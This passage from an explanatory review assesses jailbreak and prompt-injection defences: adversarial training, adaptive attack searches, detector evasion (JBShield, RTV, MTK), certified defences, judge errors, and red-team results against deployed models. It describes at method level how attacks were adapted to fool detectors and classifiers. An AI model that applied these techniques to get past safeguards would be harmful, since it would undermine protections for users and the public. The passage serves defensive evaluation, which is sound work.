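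Chen and colleagues tested the models with three adaptive attacks not used in training. Two were searches with up to 800 attempts per example, one of which was the method Nasr and colleagues used on AgentDojo. The third trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and gave it ten attempts. An attack counted as successful only if all nine calls to three judging models confirmed it. The table gives the ASR in percent.

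| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | With adversarial training | With adversarial training and SecPO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Nasr and colleagues' search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1, TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1, reinforcement learning | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6, Nasr and colleagues' search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6, TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6, reinforcement learning | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

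Chen and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 without an inner loop to generate attacks against it. They used injections that PAIR had optimised against Llama 3.1, so developers can apparently reuse stored attacks across models. However, Dékány and colleagues found that MixAT was much less robust when trained on stored attacks. Chen and colleagues don't report a Qwen3.6 trained on fresh attacks, so it is unknown how much robustness, if any, their model lost by training on stored ones.

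On AgentDojo, the search succeeded against the model in 8.8% of 80 scenarios, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The model also resisted instructions written on images, although it was trained only on text. An attack allowed up to 1,600 attempts never succeeded against it, but had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in at least 77% of cases. For both Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.6, the defended model's average score on six benchmarks of ordinary ability stayed within a point of the undefended model's.

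Chen and colleagues ran these tests on their own defence, but they used a published attack that had beaten the defence's predecessor, and one of the attack's developers confirmed their reproduction. Two other limits are more important. Like PAIR, the search attacks all use a language model to propose and revise the text, so they were new to the defended model but not very different from the attacks in its training. The threat model also excludes attackers with access to the weights.

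Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the PAIR search with a continuous attack, which shifts the input vectors and is faster, but did not find it effective. This fits CAT's results on jailbreaks, where vector shifts helped much more against odd strings of tokens than against fluent rewritten requests. Most injections that still worked were also fluent, and they often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task.

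SecPO's results may not carry over to jailbreaks, because prompt injection is easier to defend against, for two reasons. The software labels the untrusted text, and the right answer is the one the model would have given without the injection, so a model that refused everything would do badly in training. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, no label separates the attack from the request, and the right answer is a refusal. The model can then easily lower its training loss by refusing too much, and only the harmless examples discourage this.

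## What evidence would show that a defence is adequate?

Whether a defence is adequate depends on the decision that rests on it. A developer who reports a low attack success rate could be making any of these claims:

- No attack exists within the threat model. Only a proof can establish this. It would allow a company to rely on the defence alone, even where a single harmful answer would be a disaster.
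- Nobody has found an attack that likely attackers could afford. The evidence for this is a well-funded search that failed. It could justify offering a model to the public, but the company would have to repeat the search as attacks improve.
- Attacks cost more than they did before. A comparison with the undefended model is enough to show this. It could justify adding the defence to existing safeguards, but not removing one of them or releasing a more dangerous model.

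Testing alone can't establish that no attack exists. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Is it useful to make attacks more expensive?

Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. An attacker can buy a few days of computing time. Cryptographers also rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, but they aim for more than any current technology can deliver.

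However, most people who try a jailbreak probably have little money, skill or patience, so even a modest obstacle prevents some harm. A company can also watch for repeated attempts and block the account. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested, but they still consider filters useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

Whether a defence is adequate depends largely on how many jailbreaks the attacker needs. If a defence raises the computing cost of a jailbreak from $1 to $13, someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon will still pay. But a scammer who needs a fresh jailbreak for each of 100,000 messages would have to pay $1.3 million instead of $100,000, and may give up.

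A defence also has to raise the minimum effort a successful attack requires, whichever method the attacker uses. Xu and colleagues measured how many tokens 13 attacks used against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. LLM-Adaptive, which uses token probabilities to guide its search, needed about 444,000 tokens per request and succeeded on 97% of requests. CodeAttacker, which presents the request as a programming task, needed 889 tokens and succeeded on 57.5%. If a defence stops only LLM-Adaptive, the attacker can switch to CodeAttacker and use about a five-hundredth as many tokens.

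Attackers can also run the most demanding part of the search on another model, where nobody is monitoring them. Xu and colleagues tested prompts made for one model on others. PAP's persuasive rewordings kept 90% of their original success rate on average, and PAIR's prompts succeeded more often on the new models than on the ones they were written for. The new models were all fairly small open models, so the same prompts may do worse against a well-defended commercial service.

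### A lesson from image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier normally follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a paper on defences that only hide this gradient. The attack then fails because it can't find the changes that would fool the classifier, although they still exist.

For example, suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. Raising a brightness of 0.33 to 0.34 has no effect, since both round to 0.3. The gradient is therefore zero, and a standard attack stops. But raising the brightness to 0.36 changes the rounded value to 0.4, which may be enough to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if that step were absent and then test the resulting image on the real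 system.

A defence can look strong because the attack searched poorly. One sign of this is an attack with access to gradients doing worse than one without, as when GCG had far less success than Best-of-N against Circuit Breakers, so a developer should run both kinds. It also helps to run each attack on the undefended model and to rerun it with many more steps. If the attack fails on the undefended model too, or does no better with ten times as many steps, its search may be inadequate.

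Testing a defence is harder for language models than it was for image classifiers. Simple algorithms that needed little compute could break most image classifier defences, and did so better than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need careful tuning, and Nasr and colleagues point out that experts working by hand still routinely outperform them. Developers have no standard attack that they can run once and trust. Nasr and colleagues also warn against treating their own attacks as a target, since a defence tuned to survive a known set of attacks may fail against the next one.

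### What it takes to adapt an attack

A developer can call a test adaptive and still use a weak attack. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined JBShield, a detector that looks for jailbreaks in the model's internal vectors. JBShield scores how harmful a prompt seems and how much it resembles known jailbreaks, and raises an alarm only if both scores are above their thresholds. Its designers had reported a 0% success rate for a version of GCG modified to target both scores, but Derya and Sunar found neither a detailed description of that attack nor any public code for it.

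Researchers tested JBShield on Llama 3 with 100 HarmBench requests, building their own attack in stages. When they optimised only against the model's tendency to refuse, JBShield caught nearly every prompt and the attack's success rate was 6.1%. Optimising only against the harmfulness score raised the success rate to 50%, and targeting both refusal and the harmfulness score raised it to 53.4%. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold every time, but JBShield raises an alarm only when the harmfulness score is also above its threshold.

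The final attack and the one aimed only at the detector each succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, against a defence with a reported attack success rate of zero. Derya and Sunar present the final attack as clearly better, but their percentages are shares of the attack strings that the search produced (94 in one case and 88 in the other), not of the requests.

To let readers judge an adaptive test, the developer should report:

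- the threat model, including whether the attacker knows the defence, sees its scores and can keep trying
- how the testers adapted the attack, with the code and the weaker versions they tried first
- the success rate at several budgets, up to the point where more effort stops helping
- the results of people who tried to break the defence by hand
- the share of requests on which at least one of the attacks worked
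- the judge's error rates, measured against human labels
- how often the model refuses harmless requests, especially ones that sound alarming

Human testers should know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give testers full details of every defence in the system. They advise academic researchers to release their defence in a form that others can easily query, and to spend some time trying to break it by hand themselves, since its designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

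### What a run of failed attacks can show

Suppose a developer makes 100 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A success rate of 3% is therefore still possible. At that rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 23 tries.

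Much lower rates can also be dangerous. If each independent try has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A developer would need about 28,000 jailbreak attempts without a success to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 10% chance of succeeding.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. The table compares two invented cases with the same success rate on the first try.

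| Tries per request | Success if every request has a 0.1% chance per try | Success if 1% of requests have a 10% chance per try and the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |

Real requests do seem to differ a lot. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each of 13 attacks for each of 12 questions. Their figures imply that in 88 of the 156 combinations of attack and question, all ten prompts had the same result. (They describe this as the attack being stable, or reliably effective, but the measure gives the same score to an attack that fails every time.)

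Many attackers learn from their failures, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. A developer therefore can't work out the risk over 1,000 tries from the success rate on one. They have to measure the success rate for several different numbers of tries and plot the curve.

### Why one attack is not enough

Xu and colleagues compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 of them measured attacks only by their success rate. Their own framework, Security Cube, also measures the resources an attack uses, its consistency and how well it transfers to other models. For defences, it measures protection, usefulness and the resources needed to run them. They used it to test 13 attacks, 5 defences and, by their count, 4 automated judges, though their comparison shows 7.

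The choice of attack can greatly change the result. The 13 attacks had an average success rate of 16.8% against o1-mini, a model OpenAI released in 2024. LLM-Adaptive never succeeded, but ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside an ordinary-looking task, succeeded on 68.5% of requests. A developer who tested only LLM-Adaptive would have seen no successful attacks, and reporting only the average would have hidden the attack that a real attacker would choose.

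Averages can hide the same kind of weakness in a defence. Xu and colleagues define a defence's success rate as the relative reduction in attacks that work:

$$\nu = \frac{\text{ASR without the defence} - \text{ASR with it}}{\text{ASR without the defence}}$$

Hidden State Guard, which screens prompts using the model's internal vectors, was the best of the five by this measure. It averaged 88% on Mistral and 92% on Llama 3, and scored at least 96% on both models against 11 of the 13 attacks. It scored only 20% on Mistral and 49% on Llama 3 against MultiJail, which translates the request into other languages. Against ActorBreaker, which spreads the request over several conversation turns, it scored 32% and 46%.

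The protection may also depend on the model. A hand-written reminder cut LLM-Adaptive's success by 96% on Llama 3 but only 16% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues used existing attacks rather than designing new ones for each defence. They note that defences like Hidden State Guard still need tests against attackers who target the internal vectors.

### How far the judge decides the result

Every attack success rate depends on the judge that produced it. Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels. The most accurate judge used several language models to assess each answer from different angles, and its overall attack success rate differed from the human one by only 0.34 percentage points. Llama Guard, a single model trained to classify unsafe text, was off by 8.33 points but used about an eighteenth as many tokens. A language model asked for a simple yes or no was off by 11.66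 points. The automated judges tended to rely too heavily on words such as "sure" and to misjudge harmful content set in a fictional story.

A small difference between a judge's ASR and the human ASR doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, because its errors can cancel out. If a judge calls ten refusals harmful and misses ten harmful answers, its ASR will match the human one. The developer needs to report both kinds of error.

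Simple agreement can mislead too, especially when few attacks succeed. Suppose two judges each call 10% of answers harmful and agree on 90% of answers. They would agree on 82% by chance alone. Fleiss' kappa, which Xu and colleagues use, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

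A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard and the group of models both scored 0.80, close to the human labellers' 0.84.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the measured success rate of attacks can depend on the judge. They gave the same 250 prompts to seven open models and scored the answers with two judges. A rule-based judge counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a refusal phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters. A language model, Phi-4, classified each answer by its content as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

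| Model | Rule-based judge | Phi-4: harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 62.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6 | 30.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 | 29.2 | 1.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2 | 20.0 | 2.8 |

Llama 3.1 is the most vulnerable model according to the rule-based judge, but the least vulnerable if only fully harmful answers count. Most of the difference arises because the judge's list of refusal phrases had only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successes because they contained curly ones. Without those 49, the success rate against Llama 3.1 would be 21.2%, close to the 18.4% for Phi-4.

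Phi-4's verdicts are not a reliable standard either. It saw only the first 500 characters of each answer, and it appears to have graded its own answers as well as the other six models'. Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful answers after seeing the results. They have not checked either judge properly against human labels, and a non-expert who looked at some of the answers found far fewer harmful. The table is therefore good evidence that the ranking depends on the judge, but it is poor evidence about which model is safest.

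### Two detectors whose designers attacked them

After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar proposed their own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). For each of the last five tokens in a prompt, RTV measures how closely the model's vectors at three layers align with the direction linked to refusal, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how far these numbers are from those of typical harmless and harmful prompts, allowing for how much the numbers normally vary together. It raises an alarm if the prompt is far from both groups. Plain harmful requests therefore pass, on the assumption that the model will refuse them.

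RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had optimised against JBShield. They then attacked RTV itself, with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 515 steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

The attack was weaker than it sounds. Its search minimised

$$-\cos(r_{18}, h_{18}) - \cos(r_{32}, h_{32}) + \frac{0.1}{d^2}$$

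where $h_{18}$ and $h_{32}$ are the prompt's vectors at layers 18 and 32, $r_{18}$ and $r_{32}$ are the refusal directions there, and $d$ is the distance from typical harmless prompts. The last term should bring the prompt closer to harmless ones. As printed, it does the opposite, because it becomes smaller as $d$ grows. This may be a misprint, but the term is also tiny. The median distance score for the earlier attack prompts was 7.1, and at that distance the term is about 0.002, while each cosine can range from −1 to 1. With either sign, the search barely took the detector into account.

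Most runs used nearly all of their 600 steps, so the 7% might rise with more steps. An attacker may not even need those steps, since RTV caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, which was not aimed at evading it. All of these results come from one model, Llama 3.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their own detector, MTK, more thoroughly. MTK keeps a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At every layer of the model, it ranks all of them by similarity to the new prompt and records the ranks of the most similar harmless ones. A harmless prompt should be close to other harmless prompts at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to resemble harmful prompts in some layers and harmless ones in others. MTK flags a prompt when its pattern of ranks is unusual.

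Four existing detectors failed against attacks adapted to evade them. HiddenDetect, for example, caught 83% of ordinary GCG prompts but at most 4% of prompts optimised against it. MTK caught 76% of adapted prompts on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna.

Ranks change in jumps, so MTK, like the rounded pixels, gives an attacker no useful gradient. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues dealt with this correctly by replacing the ranks with a smooth measure that rewards a prompt for being close to harmless examples and far from harmful ones, then optimising against that measure.

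The headline figure from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues is less certain. They estimate the share of prompts that both jailbreak the model and evade the detector by multiplying the two rates, which is correct only if the two outcomes are independent. On Llama-2, 72% of prompts jailbroke the model and 24% evaded detection, which gives 17%. Depending on how much the outcomes overlap, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 24% on Llama-2, and from 3% to 15% on Vicuna. They also chose the attack setting that jailbroke the model most often, not the one that most often achieved both outcomes, so a different setting might achieve both more often.

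Even so, their evidence for MTK is stronger than Derya and Sunar's for RTV, because the attack clearly targeted the detector and they ran it on two models. In both papers, the adapted attacks add an optimised string to the request, so neither shows how well the detector would work against an attacker who rewrites the request itself to evade it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also checked for false alarms on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. MTK flagged 2% of these, compared with 32% for HSF, which classifies prompts by their internal vectors, and 55% for SelfDefend, which has a second language model check the prompt.

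The detectors in both papers are set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, which is a lot for a large service. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the detector catches 95% of jailbreaks, it will flag about 51 of every 1,000 prompts, and only about one of those will be a jailbreak. A company could use these flags to decide which conversations to examine more closely, but it could hardly block every user who triggers one.

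### What certified defences prove

A certified defence's proof covers all attacks of a stated kind, including those nobody has invented yet, so it can support the claim that no successful attack of that kind exists.

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, is one example. In its simplest form, it deletes the last token of the user's message, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It passes the original and all the shortened versions to a safety checker and refuses the message if the checker flags any of them.

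To prove this, suppose a message consists of a harmful request $g$ followed by an attack string of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is exactly $g$. If the checker flags $g$ on its own, the program refuses the whole message, whatever the attack string contains and however much computing power the attacker used to find it.

The guarantee covers only the harmful requests that the checker detects in their plain form, so if it detects 95% of them, the proof covers those 95%. The method also needs far more computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. Protecting against a 20-token string at the end takes 21 checks, but if the attacker can scatter up to 20 tokens through a message that is 60 tokens long with the insertions included, there are more than $10^{15}$ versions to check. More checks also produce more false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts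 and its errors are independent, running 21 checks per message will flag 19% of harmless messages.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes SmoothLLM as a randomised defence. SmoothLLM relies on the fact that many optimised strings stop working if some of their characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and gets the model's answer to every copy. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal.

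Its guarantee assumes that an attack string stops working once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. From the length of the string and the number of random changes, the developer can calculate the probability $a$ that a given copy breaks the attack. With an odd number of copies $N$, the probability that the defence holds is

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, a^t (1-a)^{N-t}$$

If $a$ is 0.8, the defence has an 80% chance of holding with one copy, 94% with five and 99% with eleven. Unlike erase-and-check, it always leaves some chance of failure, so an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed. Nobody can prove the assumption about $k$ in advance, because whether it holds depends on the attack and the model.

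Neither proof covers an attacker who rewrites the request. If someone translates a harmful request or turns it into a story, the original wording no longer appears in the message, so erase-and-check can't recover it by deleting tokens. The checker may still recognise the new version, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

SmoothLLM's random changes may break an attack less often when the request is rewritten in ordinary language, because such a request can still make sense after a few typing errors. If $a$, the probability that the changes break the attack in a single copy, falls to 0.4, the defence holds with a probability of 40% with one copy and only 25% with eleven. Extra copies weaken the defence in this case because a majority vote favours the more likely outcome, which is now that the attack succeeds.

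A proof that a defence withstands reworded requests would need an exact definition of which texts ask for the same harmful thing. The nearest equivalent is a judge's verdict, which can be wrong.

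## How well do the safeguards of deployed models hold in 2026?

Most of the tests so far used small open models that anyone can download. Companies run their main products on their own servers, where they can also screen messages, monitor accounts and change the safeguards at any time.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1) with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and used the lab's own open-source attack software, so the lab has some interest in showing that the software works. Franco describes the study as independent of Anthropic and says nothing about commercial interests.

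The study used four families of attack: TAP, PAIR, PAP (with one rewording per request) and H4RM3L, which disguises the request in fixed ways, such as encoding it. The study counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

H4RM3L had an attack success rate of only 0.17% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Only TAP and PAP were run against all three models. The table gives the results in percent.

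| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAP | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| **Both attacks together** | **5.76** | **2.72** | **8.19** |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| PAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

An attacker who tries both would succeed on between 8.8% and 16.4% of requests to Fable 5.1, depending on how often the two succeed on the same requests. For Opus 4.8 the range is 8.5% to 11.5%, and for Fable 5 it is 5.0% to 5.4%.

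Fable 5.1 appears to be three times as vulnerable as its predecessor, Fable 5, but Franco attacked it with a newer attacking model. Franco doubts that the newer attacker explains the gap, partly because he says the gap on TAP is zero once blank replies are excluded, but the study's own table gives 9.74% and 12.07%. Franco also expects a stronger attacker to improve all attacks about equally. But PAP gets only one try, so the quality of the writing may matter more than in TAP, where feedback can make up for a weak first attempt. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but nobody has done it. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is even less certain, because it reverses if one or two judges are enough to count a success.

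The requests also vary in how much harm they could do, from malware to bad medical advice and copyright infringement. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. On cybersecurity, 1.2% succeeded, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5 and 9.2% for Opus 4.8.

### Did the test reach the model or the whole product?

It probably reached something in between. Franco sent the prompts through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model, and notes that output filters and account monitoring were "not modelled" and would lower the success rate in practice. However, companies can also filter API traffic, and outside testers can't switch those filters off.

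Fable 5 returned no text for 44% of attempts. Franco treats these blank replies as the model declining to engage, but a model that declines usually writes a refusal, so such filters may have stopped some of the answers. The study doesn't establish which happened, so the 2.72% can't be read as a measure of Fable 5's own refusal training or as the success rate an ordinary customer would have.

### Why companies add more layers

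OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. In the two larger versions, Sol and Terra, classifiers also read the model's internal vectors and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower language model reads those and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI may also review, restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep asking for such answers.

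Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different prompts. Suppose a model complies with 10% of attack prompts and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get through both. OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately to make their errors less alike. But an attacker will search for prompts that defeat both at once, so the real figure is likely to be higher than the product of the two failure rates.

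On difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, missing about one in 20 and one in five respectively.

OpenAI relies partly on serious cyberattacks taking dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. That is true only if a failure forces the attacker to start again. If each of 100 steps gets past the safeguards 90% of the time, the chance of completing all 100 without a failure is about one in 38,000. But an attacker who can retry blocked steps needs only about 111 tries on average to complete all 100. Account bans matter because they make retrying harder.

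With these layers in place, a company can accept a model that refuses a little less. Without the other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to 94.3% of severe biology requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It handled 98.9% of harmless biology questions without over-refusing, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

However, the monitors described here screen for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, so the main safeguard against a request about manipulating a partner is the model's own refusal. If Anthropic's filters are similarly narrow, that could explain why Fable 5.1 did so much better on cybersecurity than on psychological manipulation. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without filters or account monitoring.

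### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the model's answer. Both are language models that Anthropic trained to recognise dangerous content. Another model wrote the example questions and answers used to train them, working from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The second classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

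The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that each work on most harmful requests in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only once is little use to them.

"Constitutional Classifiers" reports that 405 people were invited to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions. A more practical version, which was not the one attacked in those 3,000 hours, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the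 classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported new weaknesses in the original design and tested three replacements. The first is a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. In the second, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. The third, which they call production-grade, replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on vectors the protected model has already computed.

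In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost relative to the original design | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
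| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the strongest of the four, but it also faced the fewest attempts. If it were no better than the two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 weaknesses on average, and there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the original design's rate, that chance would be 12%. (This treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't quite.)

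Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production-grade system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody found one for the two-stage system during its reward programme either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Better-equipped attackers may therefore break the production-grade system too.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. A fairer baseline is the 0.073% in their own table, which makes the improvement much smaller. One refusal per 2,000 messages is low, but it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous chemicals or viruses. Working chemists and biologists may well see far more refusals. The probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

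Filters can also make a successful attack less useful, because the attacks that get past them may worsen the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of the kind that got past the original design. The gap between those two scores suggests that some attacks worsen answers much less than others.

### How much effort do experts need?

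The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the first two years. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. UKTN (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold and adds that every system the institute tested still had some weakness.

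The 2026 results don't show a further rise. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The testers found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

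Unlike a criminal, these testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged their prompt. An attacker without this help would probably need longer, but nobody has measured how much longer.

A July 2026 test gives a more favourable picture of GPT-5.6. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working with the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 designed by an experienced tester. They sent the attacks through the companies' own APIs and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

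| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The UK institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round. Timm and colleagues found none, but they deliberately used only static attacks and tested the model after OpenAI had patched the jailbreaks that the institute reported. The $14,200 is a lower bound on the cost to an attacker who keeps combining known techniques at random, and it doesn't apply to one who adapts. The low figures for Grok and Gemini are more informative, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

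The test may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. When checked against human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of successful attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to count as universal.

Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for testing earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so FAR.AI had some connection to one of the companies that did well. But all the models faced the same pool of attacks, so favouritism is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

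Newer versions are not always safer in this test either. Ten expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

### Patching safeguards after release

*Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a published proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some prompt gets past any finite set of guardrails. Like Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the proof doesn't show how hard that prompt is to find. Vassilev recommends that companies keep testing and updating their guardrails until finding a new jailbreak takes more resources than attackers have.

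OpenAI spent over 700,000 A100-equivalent processor-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes. The second result covers only this one known attack, which had not been adapted to the changes.

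Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Fable 5 returned with an improved classifier. A company can replace the classifier on a model it hosts, but it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

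Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, its more powerful model. Companies have had no common scale for judging such claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has now drafted one for cybersecurity. It scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware.

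The first score, which matters most, measures the gain over what attackers can already get elsewhere. This is a sensible measure of added risk, but it means that a jailbreak of one company's model can score lower simply because a competitor's model is easier to break. The companies that drafted the scale have an interest in low scores.

### What companies disclose about adversarial training

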